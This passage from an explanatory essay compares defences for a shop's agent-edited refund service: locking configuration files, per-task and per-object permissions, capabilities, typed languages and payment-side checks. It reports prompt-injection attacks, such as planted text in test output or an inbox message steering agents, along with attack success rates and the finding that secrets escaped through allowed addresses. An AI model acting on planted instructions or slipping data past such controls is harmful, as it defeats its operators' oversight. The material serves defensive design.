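Critics can argue that exceptions undo much of the protection, because an attacker blocked by the rule will try the exception. Sabelfeld and Sands call declassification a "hole" in the policy and compare the four questions to a perimeter, which is only as strong as its weakest part. FlowSeal guarantees that no protected record can leak, except when the content check wrongly returns SAFE. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' Randori agent also went through an endorsement.

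Defenders reply that the influence exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Without a stated exception, an employee who needs a new limit will find some other way to change it, and the shop may have no record of who decided what. A stated exception shows reviewers which line of code to inspect and lets the shop look up who approved the limit, and when, after a wrong payment. Kanniwadi and Myers' theorem makes this reply precise by proving that, for some programs, the exceptions are the only places an auditor has to examine.

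The theorem helps only if a checker has analysed the rest of the program. If the refund service is ordinary Python code that nobody has analysed, E3 and E4 can reach payments without going through any exception, and the list of approvals would be misleading. The list also has to stay short enough for someone to read, and standing permissions for whole programming languages make the list almost useless.

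Even a good record usually helps only after the money has gone. If the finance owner approves a bad limit, the 200-euro maximum caps each wrong refund immediately, while an audit might not find the mistake for weeks.

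## Would locking settings or guarding the effect be enough?

The 200-euro maximum limits the damage from a bad approval without using any labels, so the shop might not need to track influence. In several published tests, agents under flow rules completed only about half as many tasks as agents without them, and the rules work only if someone labels the data correctly. The shop knows which payment it wants to protect, and a backward slice from `pay` finds the four carriers. The shop could make those carriers read-only, give the agent narrower permissions, or check each payment just before it goes out. All three measures are older and simpler than tracking, and if the shop uses them well, labels may prevent little further harm.

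### Locking the carriers

A read-only carrier needs no label because the agent can't write to it. In Codex, OpenAI lets users make each path writable, read-only or inaccessible, and a rule for a specific path overrides the rule for the folder that contains it. One sample profile keeps the settings for development containers read-only while the rest of the project stays writable. The shop could treat `limits.yaml` the same way.

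Environment variables need a different method, because each program inherits them from the one that starts it. The harness can instead build a new environment for each command. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy*, describes the steps in Codex:

1. Start with all of the user's variables, a minimal set or none.
2. Remove variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, unless the user has turned this off.
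3. Apply the user's own lists of variables to exclude or keep.
4. Set any values that the user has fixed.

The second step would leave `PAYMENTS_MODE` in place, since its name contains none of those words. The shop could fix its value at "test" in the fourth step, but the agent might still set the variable in its own command. A safer option is to keep the live payment key away from the trial copy, so that switching the copy to live mode can't move money. In the cloud version of Codex, OpenAI removes configured secrets before the agent starts work.

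Locking all four carriers has these results:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| E1 | The agent can't raise the limit |
| E2 | The agent can't change a locked file that sets the mode, and the trial copy has no live key |
| E3 | The agent can't convert the column, even if someone asks it to |
| E4 | The agent can't change the account number, because its database account is read-only |
| E5 | The agent can't change the log colour until the shop moves it to another file |

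This is enough when the shop has few carriers, knows them all and rarely needs the agent to edit them. If the refund limit changes twice a year, a person can change it by hand, and tracking it would add work for little benefit.

The list has to be complete, though. The paths that vendors protect by default won't help much with payments. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, for example, always denies writes to shell start-up files, Git hooks and SSH configuration. Lists can also grow quickly. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* describes a deny list that protected just two paths but grew from 14 rules to 586 in five weeks. The last revision closed gaps for 15 commands that the list had blocked for a folder but not for a single file. Most of those rules named commands, so a list of read-only files would be much shorter, but it would still miss a new carrier until someone added it.

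E3 is harder to prevent this way because editing the schema may be the agent's task. If a developer asks the agent to move the shop to cents, someone has to unlock the column, and the lock then no longer protects against a bad conversion.

### Permissions for a single task

A harness can give the agent only the permissions that its current task needs, instead of locking a file permanently. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String*, sets these permissions before the agent reads any file contents. A separate model call takes the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will require. Ordinary code checks the prediction and then freezes it, so text that the agent reads later can't add permissions.

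Each permission combines a type of effect *e* (reading, writing or running a command) with a test φ on the arguments. A call to tool *t* with arguments *a* goes ahead only if the agent holds a permission for which

eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(*a*) is true.

When the main agent delegates work, the sub-agent gets only part of the task's permissions. The sub-agent that runs the tests can't edit source files, even if another sub-agent can. Text planted in the test output may persuade it to try, but the harness blocks the edit.

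The researchers tested CapScope on five small Python bugs, with planted instructions in five kinds of place. Each setup had 75 runs, all with the model qwen3.5-flash:

| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Bug fixed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user may do | 47 | 72 | 145 s |
| The same, minus a fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 s |
| One set for the task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 | 68 | 194 s |
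| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 s |

The fixed list hardly helped because the planted actions were ordinary project work that it didn't cover. CapScope sharply reduced successful attacks with little loss of useful work, but runs took about twice as long, partly because agents kept retrying refused actions. The test used only five small bugs and one model, which is too few to predict the rates on larger projects.

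In the shop, CapScope would stop E1 and E5 during an unrelated bug fix, since that task doesn't need `limits.yaml`. It would also stop E3 and E4 if the agent had no permission for commands that change the database, and E2 if the agent had no permission for the file that sets the mode. But if an employee asks for a new log colour, the agent needs permission to write `limits.yaml`, and that permission covers the whole file, so it also allows E1. If the task is the conversion to cents, E3 is within the agent's permissions. The paper acknowledges that planted text can lead the agent to misuse permissions it has, and that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data. It leaves those cases to information-flow controls and sandboxing.

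### Permissions tied to objects

Permissions usually refer to a file by its path, but a path may lead to a different file from the one the reviewer intended. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many flaws in coding agents to this gap between the name a check approves and the object a later step uses. Commey's system, ZTAC, confines the agent to a sandbox where every request for a file, program or network connection goes through a broker. The broker finds the actual object, decides whether to allow access and, for files, confirms at the moment of use that it has reached the same object.

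ZTAC also applies the first measure. The broker starts programs with a cleared environment, and the agent can't write to Git's metadata directly.

An approval in ZTAC works once, expires after ten minutes, and covers only the exact request and object that the reviewer saw. If the finance owner approves a write that sets the refund limit to 150, the agent can't use that approval to write 10,000. Similarly, each CompGuard permission lasts for a single tool call.

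Commey tested ZTAC with 74 scripted attacks, including replays of 10 publicly disclosed incidents, and assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| A list of allowed tools and commands | 66 | 0 |
| The same list and a sandbox for commands | 56 | 0 |
| ZTAC | 2 | 14 |

With ZTAC, 43 of 46 ordinary operations worked, with 8 requests for approval. Only 4 of 7 longer workflows succeeded, because the others had to start further programs, create a virtual environment or use a Git shortcut that ZTAC forbids. The test used one small Python project, and Commey built both the system and the attacks. During development, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC. Seven were gaps between names and objects, which suggests that such gaps are hard to avoid even for someone looking for them.

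For the shop, ZTAC's default rules would hold E2 for review if the mode is in an `.env` file. They would allow E1 and E5, because no default rule covers `limits.yaml` and ZTAC permits writes to files that match no rule. The agent couldn't connect to a database server to make E3 or E4 directly, but it could still write a conversion script for the shop to run later. Commey calls the rules for files that other tools run "an enumeration" and says only a review can judge some edits, such as changes to a test or a build file.

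Both successful attacks sent out a disguised secret through an allowed address. Commey proposes information-flow tracking or a policy of never giving one agent both sensitive data and a way to send it out.

### The confused deputy

After E1, the refund service pays with its own permission, so checking that permission can't reveal that the agent caused the payment.

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes this problem at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. A compiler there had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

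The compiler had both its own authority and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using for a particular write. Adding rules didn't solve the problem, and Hardy recalls that the conditions for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

The refund service is a deputy in the same sense, since it pays with its own authority but follows a limit that the agent wrote. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives a multi-agent example. A user asks one agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and text in one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent but drops the read-only restriction. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it can identify the caller but can't tell whose text led to the call.

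Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The compiler would hold one token for the statistics file, and each user would supply another for their own output. A user without access to the billing file would have no token for it.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capabilities can't prevent every such attack. By their definition, a program is safe if at least one of these conditions holds for each protected value:

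1. The final value is the same whatever the attacker does.
2. The attacker could have written that value there directly.

Capabilities stop an attacker from choosing which object the deputy changes, as at Tymshare. They don't help when the deputy already has the right token and the attacker supplies a value, as in E3 and E4, or decides which branch runs, as in E1. Rajani and colleagues show that capabilities are sufficient if trusted programs never hold tokens for the protected values, but under that restriction the refund service couldn't pay anyone. Tracking with a program-counter label prevents all the attacks in their model, and endorsement allows the influence that a deputy accepts on purpose.

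This is a stronger argument for tracking than the test results, because it holds however carefully the shop assigns permissions.

### Languages that restrict what the agent can write

A typed programming language can attach the missing information to a value. In ELBA, Zhou and colleagues' system, the agent acts by writing Haskell programs, and before each program runs, a type checker rejects it if it doesn't fit the declared types. Their main example is an agent that compiles bibliographies and may save only entries from the DBLP database. The library gives the type `Trusted` to each entry it fetches. The agent's code can sort and select these entries but can't create them, and the function that writes to the file accepts only `Trusted` entries.

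Haskell's types also record which side effects a program may have, so the agent can't bypass the rule by writing to the file another way. An agent can start sub-agents only with limits at least as strict as its own.

The shop could declare its function for changing the refund limit like this:

```
setRefundLimit :: Approved Euros -> SettingsChange ()
```

If only the finance department's form can produce an `Approved` value, the checker rejects a limit of 10,000 that the agent made up. A separate function could accept any log colour, so E5 would pass even though the log colour and the limit are in the same file. `PAYMENTS_MODE` and account numbers could also require approved values, which would cover E2 and E4. Types can also catch E3, because passing `Cents` to a function that expects `Euros` fails the check.

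These guarantees cover only code inside the typed system. The shop's service is written in Python and reads an ordinary file, so an agent that can edit that file another way could bypass the types. The shop would have to route every change through the typed functions or rewrite the service.

On the messaging tasks in AgentDojo, ELBA completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies. Under simulated attack, however, all four models completed fewer tasks with ELBA's flow policy than without it. ELBA is only partly an alternative to tracking, because `Approved` works as a label that the compiler checks.

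### Checking the payment itself

A check on the payment works whichever carrier the agent changed, even one that nobody listed. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example similar to the shop's, in which a policy for a refund tool lets only a user called John process refunds and sets a limit of 500 dollars. The policy runs in a gateway that intercepts an agent's tool calls. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security teams can write such rules without changing the agent's code. AWS argues that the model can't get around a check outside both the model and the application, and that people can verify the check separately.

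Even a rule this short needs testing. The requirement in the example allows refunds of 500 dollars or less, but the policy allows only amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly 500.

The gateway wouldn't protect the shop as it stands, because the agent never calls the refund tool. The shop would need a similar check between the refund service and the payment provider, with its limit stored where the agent can't change it. A ceiling of 200 euros would have these results:

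| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| E1 | Blocks a refund of 2,500 euros but allows one of 150, which the old limit would have refused |
| E2 | Allows the trial copy to pay 60 euros |
| E3 | Allows 80 euros on an order of 0.80 |
| E4 | Allows 60 euros to the wrong account |
| E5 | Allows the correct refund |

The ceiling reduces the largest loss from E1 and never blocks a refund because of the log colour. It misses E2, E3 and E4 because their amounts look normal. Small errors can add up. After E3, the shop would overpay by 79,200 euros on a thousand refunds for orders of 0.80 euros. A daily limit on total refunds would reduce that loss.

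A better check would compare each refund with the customer's original payment. The provider could refuse to return more than the customer paid, or to send money to a different account. This would stop E3 and E4 without any labels, and E2 as well if the trial orders are invented. This check is probably the best argument against tracking for this shop. It wouldn't stop a 150-euro refund after E1, because the customer paid 150 euros. It also requires a reliable record that the agent can't change, and some effects don't have one. For example, if the shop compensates customers for late deliveries, no earlier payment determines the right amount.

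### Harm that takes several steps

Each of these checks examines one action at a time, so it can miss harm that several acceptable actions cause together. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 attacks of five steps each and 12 harmless coding workflows. An idealised policy that checked each action separately against the task missed 4 of the attacks, because every step in them was within the task's scope.

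Crude tracking, which used a single mark for "has read untrusted data", blocked 10 of the 12 harmless workflows. The researchers' own system, which used finer labels and recorded where files came from, stopped all 12 attacks and blocked none of the harmless work. They wrote the scenarios themselves, so the results are weak evidence about how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

The conversion to cents could get past the simpler measures even without an attacker. The developer has to unlock the column to convert it, the task's permissions include the change, and a fixed ceiling accepts the wrong payments. If the shop can't compare refunds with the original payments, it needs a way to find out, before accepting the new schema, that `pay` still expects euros.
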